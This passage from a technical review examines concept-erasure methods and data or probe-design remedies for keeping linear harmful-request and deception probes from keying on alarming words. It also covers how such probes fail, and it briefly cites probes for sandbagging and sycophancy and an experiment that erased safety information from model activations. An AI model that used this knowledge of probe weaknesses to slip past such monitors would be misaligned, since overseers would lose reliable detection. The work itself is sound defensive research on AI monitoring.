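The first term after the first inequality is zero because the erasure is perfect. At r = 0.8, knowing the cue leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about harm, so erasure removes more than half of the one bit needed to identify every harmful prompt. None of that bit can survive at r = 1, and all of it can at r = 0.

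*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also gives a bound for partial erasure. An eraser that keeps u bits of information about the original activation X must reveal at least u − H(X | A) bits about the concept A. For some data, no eraser can reach this minimum.

The strict limit does not apply to RLACE, because RLACE only has to stop linear classifiers from detecting the cue. Without noise, for example, y − 0.8z survives erasure. It is positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one, so harm remains fully detectable. The cue also remains detectable, but only by a nonlinear classifier.

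The limit applies to any eraser that must make the cue completely undetectable in the correlated data, however much information about harm it uses. Complete undetectability is the wrong requirement for a safety probe, because if harmful prompts really do contain "kill" more often, even a perfect detector of harm will partly predict the word. The developer needs a probe that treats prompts with the same intent alike, whatever their wording.

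### Erasers that use the harm label

Two methods give the eraser both labels to try to protect the main task. They delete different directions, and the direction determines whether a method can help a retrained probe.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) introduces JSE, a method that fits two logistic regressions at the same time, one for the unwanted concept and one for the main task, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. JSE deletes the main-task direction from a working copy of the activations and repeats the fit until it finds no further main-task directions. It then records the remaining direction for the unwanted concept and starts again to look for another. It uses statistical tests to decide when to stop. Finally, it removes only the recorded directions of the unwanted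 concept from the original activations.

In the worked example, the best perpendicular pair is the two true axes, so JSE would delete the first axis and leave harm intact, even at r = 0.8. Unlike the methods that equalise the class averages, JSE deletes a direction other than δ, so its advantage can remain after retraining. The cue is still linearly predictable in the correlated data, but only because harm predicts it.

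Holstege and colleagues report that JSE outperformed existing concept-removal methods on two image datasets and on MultiNLI. JSE's main weakness is that it assumes the two concepts are perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues suggest that in a large activation space, each concept may have enough directions for JSE to find perpendicular parts that still predict the labels well. But if the shifts for alarming wording and harmful intent overlap in every direction that predicts the labels, JSE will either leave part of the cue or delete part of the harm signal.

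Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take a different approach. Their method, SPLICE, makes the unwanted concept linearly undetectable, as LEACE does, while leaving the covariance between the activations and the main-task label exactly as it was. In symbols, P must satisfy

PΣ(x, z) = 0 and PΣ(x, y) = Σ(x, y)

where Σ(x, z) is the covariance between the activation and the cue, and Σ(x, y) is the covariance between the activation and harm. Among all the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. The two covariances must not point in the same direction, so the method has no solution at r = 1.

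SPLICE gives a linear probe retrained without regularisation no advantage over LEACE or Mean Projection. All three delete δ, and Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions after such retraining.

In the worked example, SPLICE preserves the average difference between harmful and harmless inputs but loses information that distinguishes them. Like Mean Projection, it keeps only y − 0.8z, but it makes the output 4.6 times as large. This restores the covariance with harm but enlarges the noise by the same factor, so accuracy on the common pairings is still 62 percent.

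SPLICE can affect the accuracy of a regularised probe, because it enlarges the part of the activation that varies with harm, so the probe can rely on that part with smaller weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested this on biographies, erasing gender while predicting whether someone was a professor, and on online comments, erasing the language while predicting toxicity. They varied the correlation between the erased and predicted labels in the training data, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. At high correlations, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL. In the biography experiment, the difference vanished as they weakened the regularisation.

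The toxicity result is encouraging because safety probes usually use regularisation. But language isn't a word cue that helps make a comment toxic, and the paper has no theory of when SPLICE should do better than LEACE.

The choice of eraser matters more when nothing is retrained. In one experiment, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters edited the last layer of Llama models and measured how likely the models were to continue a sentence about a profession with "he" instead of "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the assumption that a plumber is male, while keeping facts, such as a waitress being female. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" increased for each one-unit rise in a profession's factual male score.

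| Model | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE retained more of the factual effect than the other erasers, but the effect was stronger than the original in both Llama 2 models and weaker in Llama 3 8B. SPLICE also exaggerated preserved information in an experiment with photographs of faces. When it erased smiles while preserving information about glasses, it tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

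The equivalent figures for stereotypes fell from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88 with all three erasers. A value of 1 means no effect, so after erasure, stereotypically male professions made "he" slightly less likely, after accounting for the factual score. This may be the same reversal as in the worked example, where the cue counts against harm after erasure.

SPLICE could therefore help a developer who wants to keep an existing probe's weights, but one who retrains the probe gains more from choosing a better direction to delete. If harm labels are available, the developer can find the cue's direction simply by comparing harmless prompts that contain the cue with harmless prompts that don't. This method doesn't assume that the cue's direction is perpendicular to the harm direction.

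## What survives a linear erasure

Even with well-balanced prompts, a linear eraser only makes the average activations of prompts with and without the cue equal, and every other difference between the two groups remains. The second main objection to the proposal is therefore that the probe may still use the cue, which may survive as a nonlinear pattern or in a synonym missing from the developer's word list. For a linear probe, gaps in the word list are the bigger risk.

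### Nonlinear probes

A cue can survive even when the prompts with and without it have equal averages. Suppose that along one axis, all prompts without the cue sit at 0, while half of the prompts with the cue sit at −2 and half at 2. Both groups average 0, so a method that equalises the averages does not change this axis. A linear score along it ranks half of the cue prompts above the other group and half below, giving an AUROC of 0.5. But the distance from zero identifies the cue perfectly, and a neural network can compute it with two hidden units. For a prompt at position x, one unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other does the same for −x, and their sum is |x|.

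After applying RLACE to GloVe word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues could still recover gender with a small neural network or a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. This doesn't contradict the claims made for RLACE, which is meant to stop only linear predictors.

The same thing happens in newer models. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erased gender, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or the safety of a response from the middle-layer activations of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the erased concept, with an accuracy that averaged 18.6 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Sycophancy was an exception, because linear erasure removed it.

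They also deleted two more directions, the ones along which the spread of the activations differed most between the two groups. This lowered the network's advantage to 8.9 points. About half of what survived LEACE was therefore a difference in spread, as in the example with −2 and 2.

A probe with hidden layers or an attention probe could use traces of the word cues that survive linear erasure. An attention probe computes a weight for each token from its activation, then takes a weighted average over the tokens. Its score is not linear in the activations because each activation affects both the weight and the value that the weight multiplies.

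A linear probe is much safer on prompts like those used to fit the eraser, because it gives both groups the same average score, even after retraining.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates, because the scores can still differ in spread. Suppose harmless prompts with and without the cue have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 2 with the cue and 1 without it. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2 above the average, the probe flags 16 percent of the harmless prompts with the cue and 2.3 percent of the others, so false alarms are about seven times as common with the cue. A developer should therefore compare the false alarm rates directly. If they differ, the developer could also delete the directions along which the spread differs most.

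### Measures that disagree

The usual check on an erasure is to train a new classifier for the erased concept. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, compared this check with two measures that require no training. They applied RLACE to BERT's activations for words in sentences without explicitly gendered terms. They built a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and labelled the 10,000 activations at each end of it as feminine or masculine.

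| Measure of gender bias | Before RLACE | After RLACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Association with career or family words (WEAT) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

Judging by the classifier, RLACE removed the bias completely, but the other two measures barely changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that the bias survived in a nonlinear form. This is plausible for the last measure, which is based on each word's 100 nearest neighbours, because an eraser can move "nurse" away from "woman" while leaving it next to "receptionist".

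Nonlinearity explains the WEAT result less well. A word's WEAT score is its average cosine similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. Like a linear classifier, this score computes a weighted sum of the entries in the word's vector, except that it also divides by the vector's length. If the average scores of the masculine and feminine words differ by 1.13 standard deviations, and the scores are roughly normal, a threshold on the score would classify about 75 percent of the words correctly.

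So if both measures used the same words, either the lengths of the vectors carried much of the signal, or the linear classifier missed a pattern that another linear classifier would have found. Levy and colleagues used a perceptron, a very simple classifier that can learn a poor boundary when the classes overlap. One classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that even a linear erasure has worked.

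The choice of measure can also change which eraser looks best. In a second experiment, Levy and colleagues compared two ways of extending INLP to several grammatical properties. One looked better when measured with trained classifiers, and the other looked better on a measure that requires no training.

### Deleting the wrong direction

Sometimes the cue survives in linear form because RLACE deleted the wrong direction. Fabien Roger tested RLACE on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and reported that it "isn't very consistent". Repeated runs gave different results, though he gave no measurements of the variation. For a yes-or-no cue, the only right direction to delete is the difference between the class averages, so if runs on the same data produce several clearly different directions, at most one can be right.

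Mean Projection doesn't have this problem because it has no random start, so it always gives the same answer for the same data. It is also much faster than RLACE, which usually took Roger a few hours to run with the original code.

In an earlier experiment on GPT-2, Roger compared RLACE with a single round of INLP, which deletes the direction found by an ordinary gender classifier. INLP lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from about 95 to 90 percent and hardly changed what the model wrote. After RLACE, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The directions the two methods deleted were about 53 degrees apart.

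Shauli Ravfogel, first author of the papers that introduced both methods, replied that the difference had surprised his team too. RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, but they found that it wasn't for classification. He also acknowledged that both methods rely on correlations between activations and labels, so the directions they find needn't be the ones the model uses. This matters less for a safety probe than for changing a model's behaviour, because the probe also relies on correlations.

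*Death by a Thousand Directions* reports a related result for harm itself. For each of 55 kinds of harmful content, the study deleted the direction of the probe's weights from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probes were again highly accurate across layers and categories.

The new probes were linear, so they must have used linear information that the deletion had missed. Deleting a classifier's weight direction often fails to erase what the classifier detects, which is a simpler explanation than the study's suggestion that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. The study didn't test whether deleting the difference between the class averages would have worked better.

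It also used only ten harmful prompts for each category and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The weapons probe gave some of its highest scores to "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", so the original probes, and perhaps the new ones, may have relied on accidental features of a few prompts.

If the result holds on better data, it is mildly encouraging for the proposal. It would mean that several directions carry information about harm, so a probe could still detect harm after losing one. But several directions could also carry information about a word cue, in which case deleting only a cue classifier's direction would leave much of the cue in place.

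### Words the list doesn't contain

The cue label is a single bit that records whether a prompt contains a listed word. If the list contains only "kill", a prompt with "murder", the Spanish "matar" or "get rid of my neighbour" is labelled as free of the cue. These prompts may still have an alarming tone that a probe can detect, and the fitting procedure doesn't target it.

Erasing the direction for a listed word can also shrink the shift that an unlisted word causes, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two words' shifts. If "kill" is listed and "murder" is not, erasing the direction for "kill" multiplies the length of the shift from "murder" by the sine of that angle. At 20 degrees, 34 percent of the shift remains, at 45 degrees 71 percent, and at 90 degrees all of it. Nobody appears to have measured these angles for alarming words.

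Roger's work on gender gives some reason for optimism. He fitted RLACE to English sentences in which "she took" leads to "her" and "he took" leads to "his". To test the resulting direction, he took two sentences that differed only in gender, replaced one activation's component along that direction with the other's, and checked whether the model's prediction switched to match.

The direction also worked to some extent on less similar sentences, such as those where the model had to predict a stereotypical favourite colour or choose a pronoun for someone who "loves to dance". Ordinary classifier directions failed on these. RLACE's direction even worked somewhat in French, although Roger had fitted it only to English. This suggests that a direction fitted to a narrow set of examples can capture more than the words in them.

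This experiment doesn't show that deleting the direction would remove gender from French sentences, because other directions can also carry part of the concept. Roger later added that deleting a gender direction had not consistently reduced bias on standard tests. Gender may also be an unusually favourable case, because a language model constantly uses it to choose pronouns, whereas a developer's list of alarming words may not match any single concept in the model.

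A developer can add synonyms and translations to the list of words to erase, but a longer list raises the risk of erasing information about harm too. A word list doesn't cover sentence structure, which mattered at least as much as word choice in the experiment on cleaned prompts.

These gaps affect a linear probe immediately. If "murder" still shifts the activation after "kill" is erased, the probe can give that shift a large weight, and retraining will tend to produce such a weight if "murder" correlates with harm in the training data.

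### Other tokens and layers

An eraser's guarantee covers only the kind of activation used to fit it. Roger found that gender directions from different layers of a model could have little in common, because the direction seemed to change gradually through the network. An eraser fitted at layer 10 may therefore remove little of the concept at layer 20. Likewise, one fitted to the activation of the last token may not work on the activation of the word "kill".

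For a probe that averages over tokens, the developer can simply average each prompt's activations and fit the eraser to those averages. Because the projection is linear, projecting each token's activations and then averaging gives the same vector as projecting the average.

The developer can also handle a linear probe that reads several layers at once by erasing a separate direction from each layer. If the two groups have equal averages in every layer, their averages stay equal when the probe joins the layers into one long list of numbers.

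Maximum pooling instead keeps the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens. Suppose one entry has the values 2, −1 and −1 across the three tokens of every prompt with the cue, and 0, 0 and 0 in every prompt without it. Both groups average 0, but the maximum is 2 with the cue and 0 without it. An eraser that equalises the token averages would leave this entry unchanged, even though a linear probe on the maxima could use it to detect the cue perfectly.

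The solution is again to pool first and fit the eraser to the pooled vectors, after which the usual guarantee for linear probes applies. This is harder with an attention probe because its token weights change during training, so the developer has no fixed pooled vectors to erase beforehand.

### Nonlinear erasers

One way to remove nonlinear traces is to compute many nonlinear functions of the activation, such as products of its entries, and apply a linear eraser to the results. A version of RLACE does this with kernels, which measure how similar two activations are in terms of these functions without computing each function. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only classifiers that are linear in the chosen functions. A classifier that uses other nonlinear functions may still detect the concept.

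Their own method, Obliviator, tries to make the activation and the concept statistically independent. It measures their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the activation and of the label. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the two are independent. The estimate from n examples is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

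K contains the similarity of every pair of activations, L contains that of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when examples with the same label tend to have similar activations.

Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the unwanted concept falls. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original activations, with the activations from the previous round and, if available, with the labels of the main task.
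2. Find functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the unwanted concept but vary strongly with the information to keep. Their values become the activations for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested this on BERT, erasing gender from biographies and race, inferred from dialect, from tweets. Obliviator brought the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear classifiers close to guessing, while the best rival eraser left it 8 to 14 percentage points above that level. RLACE was not one of the rivals. The erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the researchers made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in the data, so a better eraser doesn't avoid the problem of overlapping concepts.

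*MANCE* changes the activations in small steps instead:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the unwanted concept, and calculate which change to each activation would affect the prediction most.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions along which they vary. Keep only the part of the change that lies along those directions.
3. Subtract part of the activation's component along the resulting direction, limiting the step according to the distance to the neighbours.
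4. Repeat, training a new network every eight rounds.

The second step is meant to keep each edited activation similar to ones the model naturally produces, in the hope of sparing other concepts. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes two directions to reduce the differences in spread.

Avitan and colleagues compared the erasers while allowing accuracy on a second concept, which was meant to be preserved, to fall by at most three points. A new neural network predicting the erased concept beat guessing by an average of 13.8 points after INLP, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++, although MANCE++ exceeded the allowed loss in 2 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. A version that could move activations in any direction, using the same step size for every activation, left about 10 points under the same limit.

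These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues seem to have used the test data to choose the best round of each iterative method. They also measured success mainly with one kind of small neural network, similar to the kind MANCE trains against, so a different classifier might recover more. The paper is also inconsistent about Obliviator, because another comparison counts only 13 of the 39 combinations as within the three-point limit, with no advantage over guessing in any of them.

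The safety experiment used MANCE++ to try to erase information about safety while preserving information about helpfulness. The network's accuracy fell to chance in 11 of the 13 models. A powerful eraser given the wrong label could therefore remove the information a safety probe needs.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An encoder turns the activation x into a new vector z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. The training minimises

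reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises any dependence that remains. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z keeps as much information about x as any perfect eraser can.

The experiments erased gender from biographies and then predicted professions. In the table, Obliviator's lower figure is from the version without profession labels, and its higher figure is from the version with them. All figures are approximate.

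| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder did better in every model without using any profession labels. In BERT, though, its profession accuracy of 74 percent is below the roughly 79 percent that a classifier reached after RLACE. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers lowers profession accuracy by several points more than linear erasure does. The gender accuracy of 63 percent for Llama is also well above guessing.

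The guarantee assumes that the erased concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised, and report that small departures from it caused only small losses in a simulation. But the presence of the word "kill" may be far from independent of harmful intent.

Language models can also search for new erasers. d_model, a company that trains AI agents to do interpretability research, reports that its agents invented algorithms that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes, with edits as precise as LEACE's. The announcement doesn't include the algorithms or any accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence for now.

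Linear safety probes mostly don't have the problem these methods solve, and the methods add computation. A developer can fold RLACE into the probe's weights, but Obliviator and the autoencoder must run each activation through another network. MANCE searches for neighbours and computes a matrix decomposition for every activation in every round, and erasing gender with it took about eight minutes on a modern GPU.

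A nonlinear transformation can also turn a nonlinear trace of the cue into a linear one. MANCE++ applies LEACE before its nonlinear steps, so those steps could in principle make the class averages unequal again. If a developer uses a nonlinear eraser before a linear probe, it makes sense to apply Mean Projection to the eraser's output.

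## The alternative: changing the data or the probe

A probe relies on word cues because they help predict the labels in its training data. Erasing a word cue doesn't change the data, so the retrained probe can learn other shortcuts from them. The alternative is to use training data in which these shortcuts don't predict the label, or a probe that a single alarming word can't trigger.

### The next shortcut

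Erasing one cue can even cause new false alarms. As before, let a be the shift in activation from alarming wording and b the shift from harmful intent. Let f be the shift from phrasing a request as a question. Suppose a, b and f are at right angles to each other and have lengths 4, 2 and 3. Suppose also that the training set contains only mild, harmless instructions and alarming, harmful questions.

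A mean-difference probe then has the weights a + b + f and a threshold of (16 + 4 + 9)/2 = 14.5. A harmless question in mild words scores 9, so the probe does not flag it. After the developer erases a and retrains, the weights are b + f and the threshold falls to 6.5. The same question still scores 9, so the probe now flags it. The Python question, which is also harmless, scores 25 before the erasure and 9 after it, so the probe flags it both times.

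If each harmful prompt had a harmless partner with the same words and format, the class averages would differ only by b. The probe would not rely on wording or format, and nobody would need to identify either as a problem first.

Experiments on safeguard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for a language model, support the same conclusion. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that these models rely heavily on keywords associated with the harmful label in training, and do much worse when the distribution of keywords changes. Reducing the influence of these shortcuts was not enough to make the models robust. Training also had to strengthen the features that the classifier was supposed to use. Erasure removes a direction but does not strengthen the features that represent intent.

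*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* shows how much a probe's performance can drop when a developer only removes text. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour a probe was meant to detect, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Some loss was inevitable because those tokens were genuine evidence, so removing a spurious cue might lower AUROC less.

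### Pairs that share their words

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a training method called contrastive intent probing, in which harmful and harmless prompts share vocabulary but differ in intent. "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" would make a rough pair. The abstract reports that the method "substantially improves robustness" on such pairs compared with standard probes. However, it describes the work as a preliminary pilot study and gives neither the size of the improvement nor the number of prompts, so the case for the method depends mostly on its logic.

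The abstract doesn't specify a loss function either. One natural choice for a harmful prompt x⁺ and its harmless partner x⁻ is

loss = log(1 + exp(−w·(x⁺ − x⁻)))

This loss is low when the probe scores the harmful prompt well above its partner. Anything the two activations share cancels in the subtraction, so using it can't lower the loss.

Even if the word cancels out of the training differences, the probe can still react to it. If the wording shift a and the intent shift b overlap, a probe that points along b also responds to a. Suppose both shifts have a length of 2, the angle between them is 60 degrees, and the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe trained on the differences has weights along b, so an alarming word raises its score half as much as harmful intent does.

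An ordinary classifier can do better with the same prompts if it scores them one at a time. If half of the pairs contain the word, the word varies within each class, and the classifier learns to discount it. A linear discriminant, which divides out the variation within classes, reduces the word's effect to an eighth of the effect of intent. Erasing a reduces the word's effect to zero, so erasure can still help even when the data is well paired.

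The pairs can contain new shortcuts. In the pair above, "person" and "Python" still distinguish the harmful prompt from the harmless one, and a probe could learn that any mention of programming makes a request harmless. A good test is to train a classifier on the words alone. If it can tell the harmful prompts from their partners in held-out pairs, the probe could use the same words.

The choice of contrast also matters for deception probes, which developers often train on a pair of opposing instructions to the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction pair mostly determines how well such a probe performs, and that targeting specific kinds of deception worked better than using one general contrast. A developer of a harmful-request probe may likewise need separate pairs for different kinds of harm, such as violence and fraud.

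Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be expensive, but a language model can do much of the work. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) built a training set about chemical weapons this way. A model extracted rules from a safety policy, and the researchers combined each rule with a persona and a situation. For every combination, they generated one harmful query and one legitimate scientific question on a related topic. The two shared a subject but not necessarily vocabulary, so the method would need a stricter instruction to produce contrastive pairs. It also needs a model that will write harmful requests. The researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had optimised for helpfulness without constraints on harmlessness.

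### Varied styles

Developers can also vary a surface feature across both classes, so that it stops predicting the label. Kumar did this with writing style when training probes for deception. The model answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. For the varied training set, Kumar added honest and deceptive answers in pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic styles. The test used Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic styles instead.

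| Probe | Gemma 3 4B, unseen styles | Gemma 3 27B, unseen styles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Plain data plus four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The figures are mean AUROCs. The probe also improved on styles that weren't in its training data, which is encouraging for a developer who can't predict every variation. The score rose most for sarcastic answers, from 0.793 to 0.932 in the larger model, while the score for childlike answers was already close to perfect.

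Training on varied data improved the 27B model's probe less than Kumar's headline comparison suggests. That comparison sets the probe's mean AUROC of 0.983 under changes of style against 0.485 in an earlier test. But the earlier probe read layer 27 and the later ones read layer 34, where a probe trained on plain data already reached 0.921. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied data added about 0.06.

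It's also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Kumar's plain probes scored these as highly as the real lies, so they apparently detect that the model has been told to lie. Training on varied styles may have made the probe detect this instruction more reliably.

### Variety without balance

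A large and varied training set is not enough if each source contains only one class. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets that included emails, coding exercises, jailbreaks and customer support chats. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

They then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the other 28 and tested on the missing one. The five probe designs had average AUROCs of only 0.81 to 0.92 on the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The other 22 datasets contained only one class, so anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. David and colleagues conclude that the probes learn a mixture of intent and surface features specific to each dataset. Adding another collection of purely harmful prompts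 would make the data more varied, but features that identify a dataset would still predict the label.

Training a more powerful classifier doesn't avoid the problem. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues studied language models fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions. The models rejected many attacks, but they had learned narrow correlations in the training data. For example, they were much more likely to reject harmless content if it came late in the prompt.

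### Requiring evidence from more than one place

He and colleagues argue that the design of the probe is also at fault. Earlier probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already been trained on plenty of harmless specialist text, yet they kept reacting to technical terms. He and colleagues attribute this to how such probes combine the scores of individual tokens, which lets a few high scores decide the result.

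Their baseline, SWiM, gives every token a linear score and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. During training, it weights the windows so heavily by their scores that the highest ones dominate. The new method keeps the sliding windows and changes the training:

1. Find the eight windows with the highest average scores in an exchange between a user and the model.
2. Average those eight scores and fit the result to the label of the whole exchange. A harmless exchange has a low loss only if its eight most suspicious windows have a low average.
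3. For harmless exchanges, add a penalty when the window scores vary a lot, with more weight on the higher scores. This discourages isolated spikes.

He and colleagues don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, because the evidence in them may be scattered. In use, the probe keeps a running average of the window scores, giving each new window a weight of 10 percent.

The rule makes it harder, but not impossible, for one alarming term to decide the score. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one token can appear in 16 of them, and a single token with a very high score could lift all eight windows that the method selects. He and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 windows and found that eight worked best. The method would have to select more than 16 windows to guarantee that at least one excluded that token.

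The results on biological weapons were still much better than SWiM's. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 97.40 to 98.21 percent. He and colleagues also used log-space AUROC, which concentrates on false alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. This measure rose from 65.35 to 82.15 percent, mostly because of averaging the top eight windows. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless exchanges, the share of harmful ones caught rose by "35.55%". This probably means percentage points, because the paper describes the rise from 65.35 to 82.15 as 16.80 percent.

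He and colleagues also tested the probes on harmless prompts with alarming words. They had a model write crossword clues, code comments, translations and other innocent requests around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, then kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on this set than on the ordinary tests. The new method beat SWiM's AUROC by 1.53 points with Llama and 2.66 points with Qwen3, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 points on the ordinary biological tests. The larger advantage is encouraging because these prompts are the closest match to the Python question. But another method did better than the new one with both models, and AUROC doesn't measure how many of these prompts a probe would flag at a given threshold.

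The new method is less reliable when alarming language fills the whole conversation, because many windows then have high scores. Most of the probes flagged players who asked how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long professional discussions full of technical terms caused similar errors.

Changing which activations the probe uses is simpler than the new training method and sometimes helped more. Developers usually train probes on a whole layer's output activations. For chemical weapons, He and colleagues found that using the output of the MLP, one component of each layer, raised log-space AUROC by 12 points with Llama, while the new training method added only 3 to 4 points.

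### Moving the point where the probe reads

David and colleagues tested remedies for another harmless surface feature, typing errors. They made about three small changes near the end of each prompt, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 97.4 percent of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4 percent with them.

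They compared three defences, and none of them was a projection:

- **Training on prompts with typing errors** cut the loss from 12 points to 3.7.
- **Reading all the tokens of the message** cut it to 0.5 points or less. A small neural network on the last token alone lost 12.5 points, so the improvement came from reading more tokens, not from the more complex probe.
- **Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message** and reading the probe at the end of it cut the loss to 0.6 points. The system discards this text before the model answers, so the user never sees its effect.

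The added text works because a typo's effect on the activations falls below 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. The effect of the word "kill" could last until the final token, because a model needs that word to understand the request, whereas it can ignore a typo. The added text did help with unfamiliar data in general, raising accuracy on left-out datasets from 77.5 to 81.5 percent.

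The study can't replace a test of erasure. David and colleagues don't establish whether typing errors shift activations along a common direction, and if there is no such direction, deleting a single one would have little effect.

### Choosing directions to keep

A developer can also leave the training prompts alone and restrict the probe to the directions that carry over to new data. Yoo and Skapars found such directions for deception with a greedy search over the 100 main components of the training activations. The search started with no components and, at each step, added the one that most improved AUROC on a new dataset. It stopped when no component improved AUROC by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the original training data, and labels from the new dataset only guided the choice of components.

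On average, the search kept 15 components for reports about insider trading, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for a third test. The restricted probes did almost as well as probes trained on the new data, with AUROCs of 0.929 against 0.936 for insider trading reports and 0.832 against 0.869 for sandbagging. The original activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed for a good probe, but ordinary training gave weight to the wrong components.

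This supports the idea behind erasure, but the search is not practical. It needs labelled examples from the new setting, and a developer who has those can get slightly better results by training the probe on them. A language model can choose the components without these labels, but this recovered only 25 percent of the possible improvement on sandbagging, compared with 78 percent on insider trading reports.

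There is also no obvious shortcut for finding the components. Yoo and Skapars also chose the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new data, then refitted the weights on the original data. On sandbagging, the refitted probe did worse than guessing. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but point in opposite directions, so weights fitted on one dataset give the wrong ranking in the other.

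### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most in what happens when nobody knows which cue is causing the errors.

| Remedy | Labels needed | Main cost | If the cue is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing a word's direction | Presence of the word, and harm labels to balance the data | Little computing; no extra cost in use for a linear probe | Can't target it |
| Pairs with the same vocabulary | Harm labels for every pair | Writing and checking the pairs | Stops rewarding any cue that both prompts share |
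| Varied styles | Harm labels, which carry over to the rewritten examples | Generating the new versions | May help if the cue resembles a feature that varies |
| Segment-level training | One harm label per exchange | Retraining the probe | Reduces isolated spikes from any term |
| Choosing components with new data | Harm labels from the new setting | Fitting many small probes | Can drop the cue if the new data expose it |
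| Choosing components with a language model | Only the original training labels | Describing and rating each component | Depends on whether the descriptions reveal it |
| Adding a fixed text | Only the original training labels | About 30 extra tokens per request | Helps with typing errors; untested on word cues |

Llorente-Saguer found that 100 labeled examples per class were enough to fit a direction for harmful intent, but those examples came from collections that differ in many ways. Prompts in a matched pair differ much less, so a developer would probably need more of them to find the direction reliably.

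### Using pairs to fit an eraser

A developer with some matched pairs can use them both to improve the data and to fit an eraser. Each pair contains one harmful and one harmless prompt with the same words, so the presence of a word can't predict harm across the set. Without this balance, an eraser would delete part of the harm signal. The set must include pairs with the word and pairs without it.

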